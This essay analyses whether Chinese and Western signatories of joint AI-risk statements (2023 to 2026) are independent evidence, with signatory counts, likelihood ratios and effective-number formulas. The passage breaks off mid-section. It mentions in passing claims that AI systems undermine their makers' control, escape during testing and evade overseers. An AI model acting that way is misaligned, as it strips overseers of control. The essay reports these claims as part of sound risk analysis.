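# How independent are the Western and Chinese signatories of AI risk statements?

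## The joint statements, who signed them, and what their agreement is said to show

Since 2023, groups of scientists, company heads and public figures have published short joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI. The statements warn that AI systems could escape human control, or that people could use them to cause mass death, and they usually ask governments to act together. Leading researchers from North America and Europe have signed several of them alongside leading researchers from China. The United States and China are rivals in AI, and the US government has for years restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese firms, so it is natural to treat signatures from both sides as stronger evidence than the same number from one side. How much stronger depends on how independently the two groups reached their view.

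Anyone who signed a statement counts as a Chinese signatory if they worked at an institution in mainland China at the time, whatever their nationality or place of training. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who signed three of the statements, therefore does not count as one, and neither do the signatories from Singapore.

### Ten statements, May 2023 to October 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the earliest of the statements, the *Statement on AI Risk*, in May 2023. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories at launch. The three Chinese signatories were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The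 Center's own list has a fourth, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and arguably a fifth, Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the Taiwanese electronics firm HTC. The counts below exclude Graylin. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* states that it verified signatures by email or personal contact.

Half of the ten statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of invitation-only meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, has organised the meetings since October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first one. Each meeting has produced a consensus statement.

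| Date | Statement | Organiser | Central claim | Signatories | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Extinction from AI should be a global priority | Over 370 at launch | At least 4 |
| Oct 2023 | IDAIS Oxford | IDAIS | AI may pose an existential risk within decades | 20 | 4 |
| Mar 2024 | IDAIS Beijing | IDAIS | AI development needs red lines, such as no self-replication | 25 | 13 |
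| May 2024 | "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (*Science*) | None; a co-authored article | Unchecked AI could lead to mass death or extinction, and governments are unprepared | 25 | 4 |
| Sept 2024 | IDAIS Venice | IDAIS | Loss of control or misuse could be catastrophic; safety is a global public good | 33 | 12 |
| July 2025 | IDAIS Shanghai | IDAIS | Some AI systems already undermine their makers' control | 32 | 15 |
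| Sept 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety and partners | States should agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 at launch | At least 6 |
| Oct 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should build superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support | Over 50,000 | Not established |
| Apr 2026 | IDAIS London | IDAIS | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse threaten all states | Not established | At least 2 |
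| Oct 2026 | Letter on containment | A group of scientists | Cyber-capable AI needs strict containment and an international body to oversee it | About 400, later 463 | Not established |

The counts for the first three IDAIS meetings come from the list of IDAIS signatories published by FAR.AI, the research organisation that first housed the Safe AI Forum. The Shanghai names come from an unofficial copy of the series' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders as signatories, two of them Chinese. Tsinghua University's Chinese-language notice, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), records that they met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April.

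Two of the ten, the superintelligence statement and the containment letter, may have no Chinese signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* gives the text of the superintelligence statement and its number of signatories, which is more than 50,000. Some of them are probably from mainland China, but a stray name on a mass petition is weak evidence of what leading scientists think. A Reuters report carried by CNA gives the number of countries represented on the containment letter as 34 but doesn't list them. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives the later total of 463 signatories. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that nearly 70 signatories are Canadian and that David Lie of the University of Toronto helped draft the letter. Neither text can serve as an example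 of agreement between China and the West until someone shows that scientists at mainland institutions signed it.

The statements differ in how strong a claim their signatories endorse. The Oxford participants wrote that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" (IDAIS, 2023). The Venice participants wrote that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", as quoted by Futurism. Because these sentences say only "may" and "could", someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could honestly sign either, as could someone who puts it at one in two. The *Science* paper makes a somewhat stronger claim. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, it describes "a very real chance" that unchecked progress ends in large-scale loss of life or in the marginalisation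 or extinction of humanity.

The Shanghai participants said that some AI systems already show both the ability and the propensity to undermine their makers' control, a claim other researchers can check. The London signatories forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors with little technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

Other texts are mainly demands, and people can support a demand without holding the belief that the organisers hope it expresses. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that the Beijing participants wanted no system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that backers of the later Red Lines call cited engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and an economist might sign because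 of unemployment alone. The containment letter followed break-outs during testing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has argued that such incidents are mainly engineering failures, did not sign it, but someone who agrees with him could still want test machines kept off the internet.

### The same people, several times over

Some of the same people signed several of the ten statements, so the statements are not ten separate instances of agreement between Chinese and Western scientists. FAR.AI lists 78 signatures on the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements (20, 25 and 33 respectively), from 47 people. Eleven people signed all three. Four of them are Chinese signatories: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Another four are Bengio, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield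 and the security researcher Dawn Song. The remaining three, Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, run FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum.

Across those three meetings, 17 Chinese signatories gave 29 signatures, with 4 at Oxford, 13 at Beijing and 12 at Venice. At Shanghai, 32 people signed. Fifteen of them were Chinese, and seven of those 15 had signed at an earlier meeting. Over all four meetings, 58 people gave 110 signatures, and 25 of those people were Chinese and gave 44 of the signatures.

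The overlap extends beyond the IDAIS series. The *Science* article has four authors who worked in China (Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi of Fudan University), and all four have also signed an IDAIS statement. Transformer noted that many signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Huang Tiejun, had already signed the Beijing text. The call's *Individual Signatories* lists Huang, Tang Jie, Brian Tse, Xianyuan Zhan and Liang Zheng. Tang and Tse had signed statements at IDAIS meetings, and Zhan had signed the extinction statement. Only Liang Zheng, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan directs, is a new signatory.

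Adding up every Chinese signature that the lists and reports identify, on the eight statements that have any, gives 60 signatures from 28 people.

| Statements signed | People | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | Ya-Qin Zhang |
| 6 | 1 | Andrew Yao |
| 4 | 2 | Xue Lan, Zeng Yi |
| 3 | 2 | Fu Ying, Zhang HongJiang |
| 2 | 10 | Gao Qiqi, He Tianxing, Huang Tiejun, Lu Chaochao, Tang Jie, Tian Tian, Brian Tse, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Xianyuan Zhan |
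| 1 | 12 | Fu Jie, Hu Naying, Li Hang, Xudong Pan, Tian Suning, Wei Kai, Xu Wei, Yang Chao, Jianyi Zhang, Zhang Peng, Liang Zheng, Zhu Yibo |

Six people supply 28 of the 60 Chinese signatures, and Ya-Qin Zhang is the only Chinese signatory to have signed every statement known to have one. Some Western signatories also recur, including Bengio, the *Science* article's first author, who signed all ten texts. But the Western lists are longer, so a few repeat signers make up a smaller share of them.

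These figures are a minimum, because the London list and the longest of the open lists probably include more Chinese names. They also involve some judgement, since the lists give no affiliation for Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has since worked at Tsinghua, and she is counted as Chinese because of that post. The listed affiliations are not always those that people held when they signed. Zhang HongJiang appears as founding chairman of an academy that had another chairman by March 2024. The lists were also edited after the meetings, as the Beijing statement lists Hinton as a Nobel laureate, although he won the prize seven months later.

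The sources also disagree about a few names. The unofficial copy of the IDAIS site lists 19, 24 and 31 signatories for the first three meetings. It omits McGurk from the Oxford and Beijing lists, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song from the Venice list. Zhang's omission is probably a mistake, since Futurism counted him among the Venice signatories at the time. The gap is larger for Shanghai, where the copy lists 32 names but Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* reported that Hinton and 20 others signed. Nothing public explains the difference. These discrepancies don't much change the main finding that the Chinese side of the agreement is a few dozen people, about half a dozen of whom account for a large share of its signatures.

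When weighing this evidence, it is therefore better to count people than signatures. Zhang's eighth signature has some value, since it may show that three more years of research have not changed his mind, but it does not add another person's opinion.

### The argument from cross-national agreement

Organisers and reporters have emphasised the national mix from the start. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, announced the Oxford statement under the headline *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, described the Venice group as top scientists "from both China and the West". Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. Tsinghua University came close to stating that agreement across different backgrounds lends weight to a shared view, in its account of an event chaired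 by the US senator Bernie Sanders. It reported that the speakers Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of Montréal "converged" on several points "despite differing academic backgrounds", including that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome. Zeng and Tegmark had both signed the Oxford statement.

The argument from agreement rests on the signatories' opposing incentives. A Western scientist might warn of catastrophe because funders reward it, because colleagues do it, or because the leading AI companies would like rules that keep out newcomers. Those pressures could produce many Western warnings about a danger that did not exist. In China the pressures ought to run the other way. A country that is trying to catch up has good reason to suspect a call for restraint from the country in front, and a Chinese scientist who repeats that call risks looking naive at home, or worse.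 If the danger were imaginary, one would therefore expect the alarm to be confined to the West. Yet the Chinese signatories include Yao, the first scientist in China to win the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Tang Jie and Zhang Peng, who lead Zhipu AI, a company that would itself have to obey the red lines. The simplest explanation is that both groups saw the same danger in the technology, despite having opposite reasons to shade their judgement.

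The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senior Chinese scientist would sign a warning with a probability of 30 per cent if AI is dangerous and 10 per cent if it is not. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who began at odds of 1 to 4 on the danger (a 20 per cent chance) moves to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. An observation that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate, however eminent the signatory. The easier a statement's wording makes it to sign when the danger is small, the closer the ratio comes to 1.

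A second signature with a ratio of 3 would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent, and ten such signatures would raise them to nearly 15,000 to 1. Ten signatures do not settle the question that thoroughly, and almost nobody thinks they do. Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the signatories have *independence given the truth*, which means that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one person's verdict does not help you predict another's. Their verdicts can still be related. Two good witnesses will usually agree because both saw what happened, and that kind of agreement is what makes a second witness valuable.

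Suppose two newspapers report on the same morning that a minister has resigned. If each had its own reporter at the ministry, the second report is strong confirmation, because two reporters working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. If both papers printed a dispatch from one news agency, the second report adds almost no evidence, because you can be fairly sure that a false report in one paper will also appear in the other. The papers then have a *shared error*, meaning the part of their possible error that comes from a common source and makes them go wrong together.

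An editor who called the ministry before printing the dispatch has made her own check, so her paper deserves some extra weight, though less than a paper with a reporter on the spot.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument from agreement. The two papers may have rival owners, opposite politics and readers in different countries, but if both subscribe to the same news agency, both can repeat its mistakes. Nationality is useful here only as a stand-in for separate sources of error, and it may be a poor one. Opposed incentives guard against shared errors that come from wanting the same conclusion, but not against those that arise because two groups learned the subject from the same teachers or signed a text they wrote together.

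Even the point about incentives assumes that a scientist's interests match his country's, which may not be true. A professor in Beijing who signs alongside Hinton and Bengio may gain more from his improved standing abroad than he loses from any disapproval at home.

### The risk claim and the opinion claim

People draw two conclusions from the joint signatures and often fail to distinguish them. The *risk claim* is that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. The *opinion claim* is that concern about catastrophic AI risk is widespread among Chinese AI scientists. The opinion claim matters in its own right because a common argument against restraint in the West is that nobody in China takes the danger seriously and China would race ahead.

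A common source can greatly weaken the evidence for the risk claim without affecting the opinion claim. Suppose most Chinese AI scientists had become worried by reading the same American textbook. The opinion claim would still be true, because it concerns only whether they are worried. But their agreement would add very little evidence for the risk claim beyond what the textbook's author had already provided, and if he was wrong, they would all be wrong too.

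Selective invitation can weaken a statement more as evidence of how common a view is than as evidence of the risk. Suppose an organiser searched China for scientists who were already alarmed and found fifteen, each of whom had reached that view alone and from their own experiments. Their signatures would be almost no evidence of how common the view is among the many thousands who weren't invited. The number of signatories would also be much weaker evidence of the risk, because a search through a large enough field will find fifteen people who believe almost anything. But the fifteen sets of experiments would still be separate evidence that a reader could examine.

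Official speeches are not direct evidence for either claim. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by a US research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, quotes Premier Li Qiang calling in July 2025 for a global governance framework with broad consensus. Such speeches may show what Chinese scientists can safely say in public, but they are not a sample of what those scientists think. The 28 known Chinese signatories are not a random sample either. For the opinion claim, they show only that at least 28 people at Chinese institutions, several of them among the most senior in the field, were willing to sign a warning about AI or a demand for limits on it.

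## How shared error reduces the weight of agreement

### Followers who copy and followers who check

A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if he would have agreed whether or not the first was right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) with a guru whose followers take every opinion from him. A thousand followers who agree with the guru provide no more evidence than he does alone, even though each of them is as reliable as he is.

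Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios. Take again the invented scientist whose signature has a ratio of 3 (30 per cent against 10). When a colleague signs after her, the reader should multiply that 3 by a further fraction:

P(colleague signs, given that she signed and the claim is true) / P(colleague signs, given that she signed and the claim is false)

If the two are independent given the truth, the fraction is again 30/10, and their combined ratio is 9. If he copies her blindly, both probabilities are 1, the fraction is 1, and the combined ratio stays at 3. Goldman noticed that a colleague who follows her 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, also adds nothing, provided the figure is the same whether she is right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

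The colleague's agreement therefore adds evidence only if he is less likely to agree with her when she is wrong than when she is right. Goldman described two ways this could happen. The colleague might have a source of his own, such as a separate experiment. Or he might start from her reasons, look for objections she never considered, and accept her conclusion only after answering them. Goldman thought a layperson could often presume some independence among scientists, because they criticise one another. But he rejected fellow philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that full independence should be the default. He replied that people in one field very often owe their views to the same third party.

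David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), objected that the principle behind the argument is not always true. He found Goldman's examples unconvincing and thought the proof rested on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey also rejected the principle, in a 2013 chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her case with a logic exam. Beth and Chad are equally good at logic and give the same answer, but Chad got his from Beth. On Lackey's view, his agreement adds nothing if he merely parroted Beth, but it adds something if he reworked her solution or at least asked himself whether she was a reliable person to copy, even though he would have had no answer without her.

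The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Goldman also gives credit to a follower who checks. Barnett, who defends the principle against Lackey, does too, arguing that nobody could have been certain in advance that the checker would agree. On his account, a check has value as long as it sometimes changes an answer.

Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so a reader with no other information puts the odds on her answer at 5 to 1. Chad then checks her work. He always accepts a correct answer and catches a mistake half the time, so he is twice as likely to agree if Beth is right as if she is wrong, and his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1. If he had solved the problem alone, with Beth's skill, and reached the same answer, the odds would have risen to 25 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, Chad's check provides about 43% as much evidence as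 his independent answer would have.

Whether a Chinese scientist would have noticed if the risk claim was wrong matters more than where he first met it. His agreement adds evidence if he read the argument in a Western paper, tried hard to refute it and failed. It adds very little if he only satisfied himself that Hinton and Bengio are serious people, because most readers already knew that.

People can also share an error without having met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, a method each of them may have discovered alone. The method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. Their unanimous verdict on one chicken still deserves only 90 per cent confidence, the same as one person's verdict, because when the method fails, it fails for all of them. Similarly, a scientist in Beijing and one in Berkeley could separately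 arrive at the same plausible but faulty argument.

### The effective number

Most signatories are less dependent than the guru's follower but more dependent than the separate witness, so we need a measure of partial dependence. The *effective number* is the number of fully independent signatories who would provide as much evidence as the actual group. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how to calculate it for sources with correlated errors.

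In a simple model, n people each estimate how dangerous AI is on a numerical scale. Each estimate is the true value plus an error with mean zero and variance V. The *error correlation* r is the fraction of that variance that people share. Each person's error is then the sum of a part that is the same for everyone, with variance rV, and a part specific to that person, with variance (1 − r)V.

Now average the n estimates. The private errors partly cancel, which cuts their variance to (1 − r)V/n. The shared error is the same in every estimate, so averaging does nothing to it. The error variance of the average is therefore

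rV + (1 − r)V/n = V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have an error variance of V/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number is n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1, as in the guru case. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n turns the formula into 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n). When r is between 0 and 1, the denominator is always larger than r, so the effective number stays below 1/r however many people sign. If half of the error variance is shared, that limit is 2, so even a million signatories carry less weight than two independent ones.

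| Signatories | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 8.47 | 3.18 | 1.96 | 1.24 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.25 |

Suppose ten signatories have an error correlation of 0.5. Together they carry the weight of 10/5.5, or 1.82, independent signatories. If each signature has a likelihood ratio of 3, the ten together have a ratio of about 3 to the power 1.82, which is 7.4. A reader who initially put the chance that the danger is real at 20 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent, whereas ten independent signatures would make the reader nearly certain.

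Clemen and Winkler remarked that the upper bounds tend to be very low, and *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a follow-up article in the same journal, still called their result surprising six years later. Extra signatories from the same circle soon add very little weight. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 signatories to 50 adds the equivalent of about one-seventh of an independent signatory. Adding one person with a different source of error can easily contribute more than adding those 40.

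### Where the formula is exact and where it is a guide

The formula gives the exact weight of the evidence if the errors are jointly normal (following the bell curve, alone and in combination), everyone is equally reliable, every pair has the same correlation, and the reader can see the estimates themselves. The average then contains all the information in the individual estimates, and it is correct to raise a single person's ratio to the power of the effective number if that person's estimate equals the average. Clemen and Winkler paid special attention to normal errors because the mathematics is manageable and the results should often be a reasonable approximation.

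Real signatories differ in reliability, and some pairs have far more in common than others. If only the correlations vary, the formula still gives the right variance for a simple average, with r as the average correlation over all pairs. But a simple average is then no longer the best way to combine the opinions, because the few people with sources of their own should get more weight.

A more serious difficulty is that readers see only whether a scientist signed, not the estimate behind the decision. How much this matters depends on how the scientists' verdicts come to be correlated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten scientists all adopt one common verdict or each judge alone, and every verdict has the usual 30 or 10 per cent probability of being a signature. The verdicts then have a correlation of 0.5. If two of these scientists sign, the ratio is 3.5, but if all ten sign, it falls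 to 3, the same as for a single signature. This is because ten people judging alone would almost never all sign, so a full list is nearly proof that they adopted the common verdict.

The result is quite different if each scientist signs when a private estimate of the danger passes a threshold, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5. Ten signatures out of ten then have a ratio of about 14, because it takes a large shared error to push all ten estimates over the threshold when the danger is small. The formula's 7.4 lies between the two results. It shows roughly how fast the value of extra signatures declines, but isn't accurate enough to justify a second decimal place.

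### Adding a second country

Now take n signatories in each of two countries. The errors of two people in the same country have a correlation of w, and the errors of two people in different countries have a correlation of b. To find the variance of the average of all 2n estimates, add up the correlations between each person and everyone on the list. Each person contributes 1 for himself, (n − 1)w for his compatriots and nb for the foreigners. The 2n people together contribute 2n(1 + (n − 1)w + nb). Multiplying by V and dividing by the square of 2n gives

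V(1 + (n − 1)w + nb) / 2n

and therefore

effective number = 2n / (1 + (n − 1)w + nb)

If each side has ten signatories and w is 0.5, the effective number for one country alone is 1.82. How much the other country adds depends on b.

| Correlation between countries (b) | Effective number, both countries | Added by the second country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 0.68 |
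| 0.4 | 2.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.09 |

If b is 0, the second country doubles the evidence, whatever the value of w. If b equals w, ten people from the second country add exactly as much as ten more from the first, which is hardly anything. The value of w mainly affects how much evidence each country provides alone. Once the countries share a fair amount of error, w makes little difference to how much the second country adds. With b fixed at 0.25, the second country adds 0.52 of a person when w is 0.3, 0.68 when it is 0.5 and 0.65 when it is 0.8.

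The argument from cross-national agreement depends on whether a professor in Beijing and a professor in Berkeley could be wrong for the same reason. One criticism of the Chinese lists is that many of the people on them work at Tsinghua and know one another well. That may be right, and it lowers the value of the Chinese signatures as a set, but it barely weakens the cross-national argument.

The two countries' opposed incentives affect the likelihood ratio of a single signature, not the correlation between errors. If a Chinese scientist is known to be so reluctant to sound the alarm that he would very rarely sign if the danger were imaginary, his signature has a ratio above 3, even if his errors overlap heavily with those of his Western colleagues. A reader can therefore accept the whole argument about incentives and still think that b is high.

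### Dividing up the error

Nobody can measure b directly, because that would require knowing how far each signatory's estimate is from the truth. One can only estimate it from the causes that would make people in both countries err in the same direction. If those causes are independent, their variances add up, and one can write each as a fraction of the total. The fractions below are invented to match the middle row of the previous table.

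| Source of error | Who shares it | Fraction of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Signatories in both countries | 0.10 |
| Literature, conferences and evidence | Signatories in both countries | 0.10 |
| Organisers and joint drafting | Signatories in both countries | 0.05 |
| Causes internal to one country | Compatriots only | 0.25 |
| Private error | Nobody | 0.50 |

The correlation between countries is the sum of the top three rows, 0.25. Adding the causes internal to one country, such as its politics, its press and its professional fashions, gives the correlation within a country, 0.50. If c is the fraction internal to one country and p is the private fraction, the average of all the signatories has an error variance, as a fraction of V, of

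b + c/2 + p/2n

With ten people on each side, this comes to 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.40, and 1/0.40 gives the effective number of 2.5 in the table. Adding a second country halves the error shared only within a country but doesn't reduce the error shared by both countries, however many people sign.

The fractions add up correctly only if each piece of error appears in just one row. For example, a student may learn a mistaken argument from his supervisor and meet it again in the supervisor's book. If the mistake goes in the "training" row, the "literature" row should include only errors he would have picked up without that supervisor. Otherwise the same mistake counts twice and b comes out too high.

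Many causes of shared error also affect only some of the signatories. If all the Western signatories and half of the Chinese ones had the same formative training, only half of the cross-border pairs share its errors, and training adds half of its variance to the average b. In this case, the Chinese signatories who trained elsewhere are the most informative because they don't share those errors.

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled expert agreement using judges who each weigh a set of cues, such as medical tests or past share prices, with some random noise. The correlation between two judges depends on how many cues there are, how strongly the cues correlate, how unequally the judges weight them, how similar the judges' weights are, and how noisy the judges are. The correlation among the cues usually mattered most. They tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball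 players, who estimated the value of professional players from a few statistics. For four groups with different statistics, the model predicted average correlations between 0.60 and 0.92. The actual averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 and came in the predicted order.

If this carries over to AI researchers, the information they have matters more than how their teachers taught them to weigh it, so literature should get a larger fraction than training. It may not carry over well, because every judge in the model sees the same cues, whereas a researcher's training partly determines which papers he reads and takes seriously.

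### Shared error and shared evidence

Broomell and Budescu also collected correlations between experts' judgements from earlier studies. These ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They can't be used as r in the formula, because r is the correlation between experts' errors. Using them as r would make almost any group of experts appear to be worth little more than one person.

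The correlation between two judges' judgements can differ greatly from the correlation between their errors. Suppose the true value varies from case to case with a variance of 8, and the judges have a shared error with a variance of 1 and private errors with a variance of 1 each. Their judgements then have a correlation of 9/10, and their errors have a correlation of 1/2. If the true value instead has a variance of 9 and the judges have only private errors, again with a variance of 1 each, their judgements still have a correlation of 9/10, but their errors are uncorrelated. So evidence that Chinese and Western scientists hold very similar views is not by itself evidence that they share errors.

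Cues that predict the truth will make judges agree, but they may not explain all the agreement. Broomell and Budescu calculated the lowest correlation between judges compatible with how well the cues predicted the truth. In the cases they examined, the correlation in their model was at least halfway from that minimum to 1.

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain the difference through the causes people share. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes every juror more lenient. The weather has nothing to do with the defendant's guilt, so any agreement it produces is shared error. In another, evidence left by the crime, such as fingerprints, influences every juror. Jurors who convict because of the fingerprints agree because of what the defendant did, so their agreement is good evidence of his guilt.

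Yet the jurors in the second example are not independent given the truth either, because if the fingerprints are misleading, they would mislead them all. Under Condorcet's classical theorem, if voters are independent given the truth and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann instead prove a theorem for voters who are independent given both the truth and all their common causes. In this theorem, a problem is "easy" if the common evidence and circumstances favour the correct answer and "hard" if they favour the wrong one. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the problem is easy. In one of their hard cases, a team of doctors all rely on a single pregnancy test that gives a false negative, so adding more doctors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

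The same holds for AI risk. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence all the signatories share points the right way, then in this model the majority would be right only 80 per cent of the time, even with an unlimited number of signatories. A reader should count that evidence once, at full strength, however many people cite it. Only the chance that it misleads them all counts as shared error.

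A paper that both sides have read therefore can't go wholly into one category. It helps to ask whether the source would have produced the same belief if the risk claim were false. A repeatable experiment in which an AI system evades its overseers would probably have turned out differently if such systems couldn't do so, whereas an eloquent analogy would have been just as persuasive either way. Many papers contain some of each, so any single figure for the literature row is a matter of judgement. Readers who have studied the experiments themselves have already counted that evidence, so they learn from the signatures only how other experts assessed it.

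### Why selection needs separate treatment

Everything so far assumes that the reader would have learned these people's views whatever they were. But a list of signatories leaves out people who declined to sign or were never asked. This creates a *selection effect*, in which people appear on the list partly because they hold the view that the reader is counting.

If someone tosses a thousand coins independently and shows you ten that landed heads, the error correlation is 0 and the effective number is 10. But you have learned almost nothing about whether the coins are biased, because he could have found ten heads whether or not they were. Barnett's test leads to the same conclusion, since you could have predicted the ten heads in advance.

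No value of r can correct for this selection. Setting r to 1 would treat the ten coins as one coin whose result you would have seen either way, which is still some evidence. Similarly, the highest possible error correlation leaves one full signature, with a likelihood ratio of 3, but if an organiser could have filled the list whether or not AI was dangerous, the ratio is 1. Selection makes each signature weaker evidence, and the effective number then applies to these weaker signatures. What organisers tell participants and write into the draft can therefore add to the shared error, while their choice of whom to invite changes the likelihood ratio.

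## Shared training at Western universities

Many of the Chinese signatories studied at Western universities, so they and the Western signatories could share mistakes about AI that they learnt there. Their signatures may therefore not represent a fully separate judgement. However, most of them finished their degrees before AI safety was an established field, which limits what they could have learnt about it there.

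### Where the signatories studied

The lists IDAIS published give posts but no degrees, so the table below relies on general knowledge of the signatories' careers, not a fresh check of university records. Dates could be off by a year or two. The table covers 13 of the 25 Chinese signatories of IDAIS statements, including all those who signed most often.

| Signatory | Doctorate | Subject | Year | Long posts abroad |
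|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Harvard; Illinois | Physics; computer science | 1972; 1975 | MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, until 2004 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | George Washington University | Electrical engineering | 1989 | US industrial laboratories, until 1999 |
| Zhang HongJiang | Technical University of Denmark | Electrical engineering | 1991 | Singapore, then Hewlett-Packard in California, until 1999 |
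| Xue Lan | Carnegie Mellon | Engineering and public policy | 1991 | George Washington University, until 1996 |
| Li Hang | Tokyo | Computer science | 1998 | NEC in Japan, until 2001 |
| Huang Tiejun | Huazhong University of Science and Technology | Pattern recognition | 1998 | None known |
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua | Computer science | 2006 | Short academic visits |
| Zeng Yi | Beijing University of Technology | Computer science | 2010 | None known |
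| Wang Zhongyuan | Renmin University | Computer science | Mid-2010s | Facebook in the US |
| Yang Yaodong | University College London | Computer science | 2021 | Huawei's UK laboratory and King's College London |
| Lu Chaochao | Cambridge | Machine learning | Early 2020s | None known after the doctorate |
| He Tianxing | MIT | Computer science | Early 2020s | University of Washington |
| Fu Ying | None; master's from Kent | International relations | 1986 | Ambassador in Manila, Canberra and London |

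Eight of the 13 have a Western degree, counting Fu Ying's master's. Li Hang studied in Japan, and the other four earned their doctorates in China.

The backgrounds of another seven are fairly clear. Tian Suning has a doctorate from Texas Tech, Xu Wei from UC Berkeley and Zhu Yibo from UC Santa Barbara. Fu Jie earned his doctorate in Singapore and then worked at Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded. Zhang Peng and Tian Tian studied at Tsinghua, and Xudong Pan at Fudan. Of the 20 people now counted, 11 (55 per cent) have a Western degree, two have a doctorate from elsewhere in Asia and seven (35 per cent) trained in China. The share of all 25 with a Western degree is between 44 and 64 per cent, depending on where the remaining five studied.

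The Chinese signatories who sign most often have stronger Western ties. Of the top six, only Zeng Yi has no Western degree. Ya-Qin Zhang, who has signed the most, is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to Tsinghua University. The academy reserves that category for scientists who are not Chinese citizens.

Counting degrees also leaves out some Western influence. Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang HongJiang, Li Hang and Wang Zhongyuan all worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where a scientist could spend years at an American company without leaving China.

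### Choosing a fair comparison

The 55 per cent share of Chinese signatories with Western degrees is hard to interpret without knowing how common such degrees are among the people who might have signed. If 55 per cent of all senior AI researchers in China had Western degrees, choosing signatories at random would produce about the same share. The figure would then give no reason to think that studying in the West makes researchers more willing to sign.

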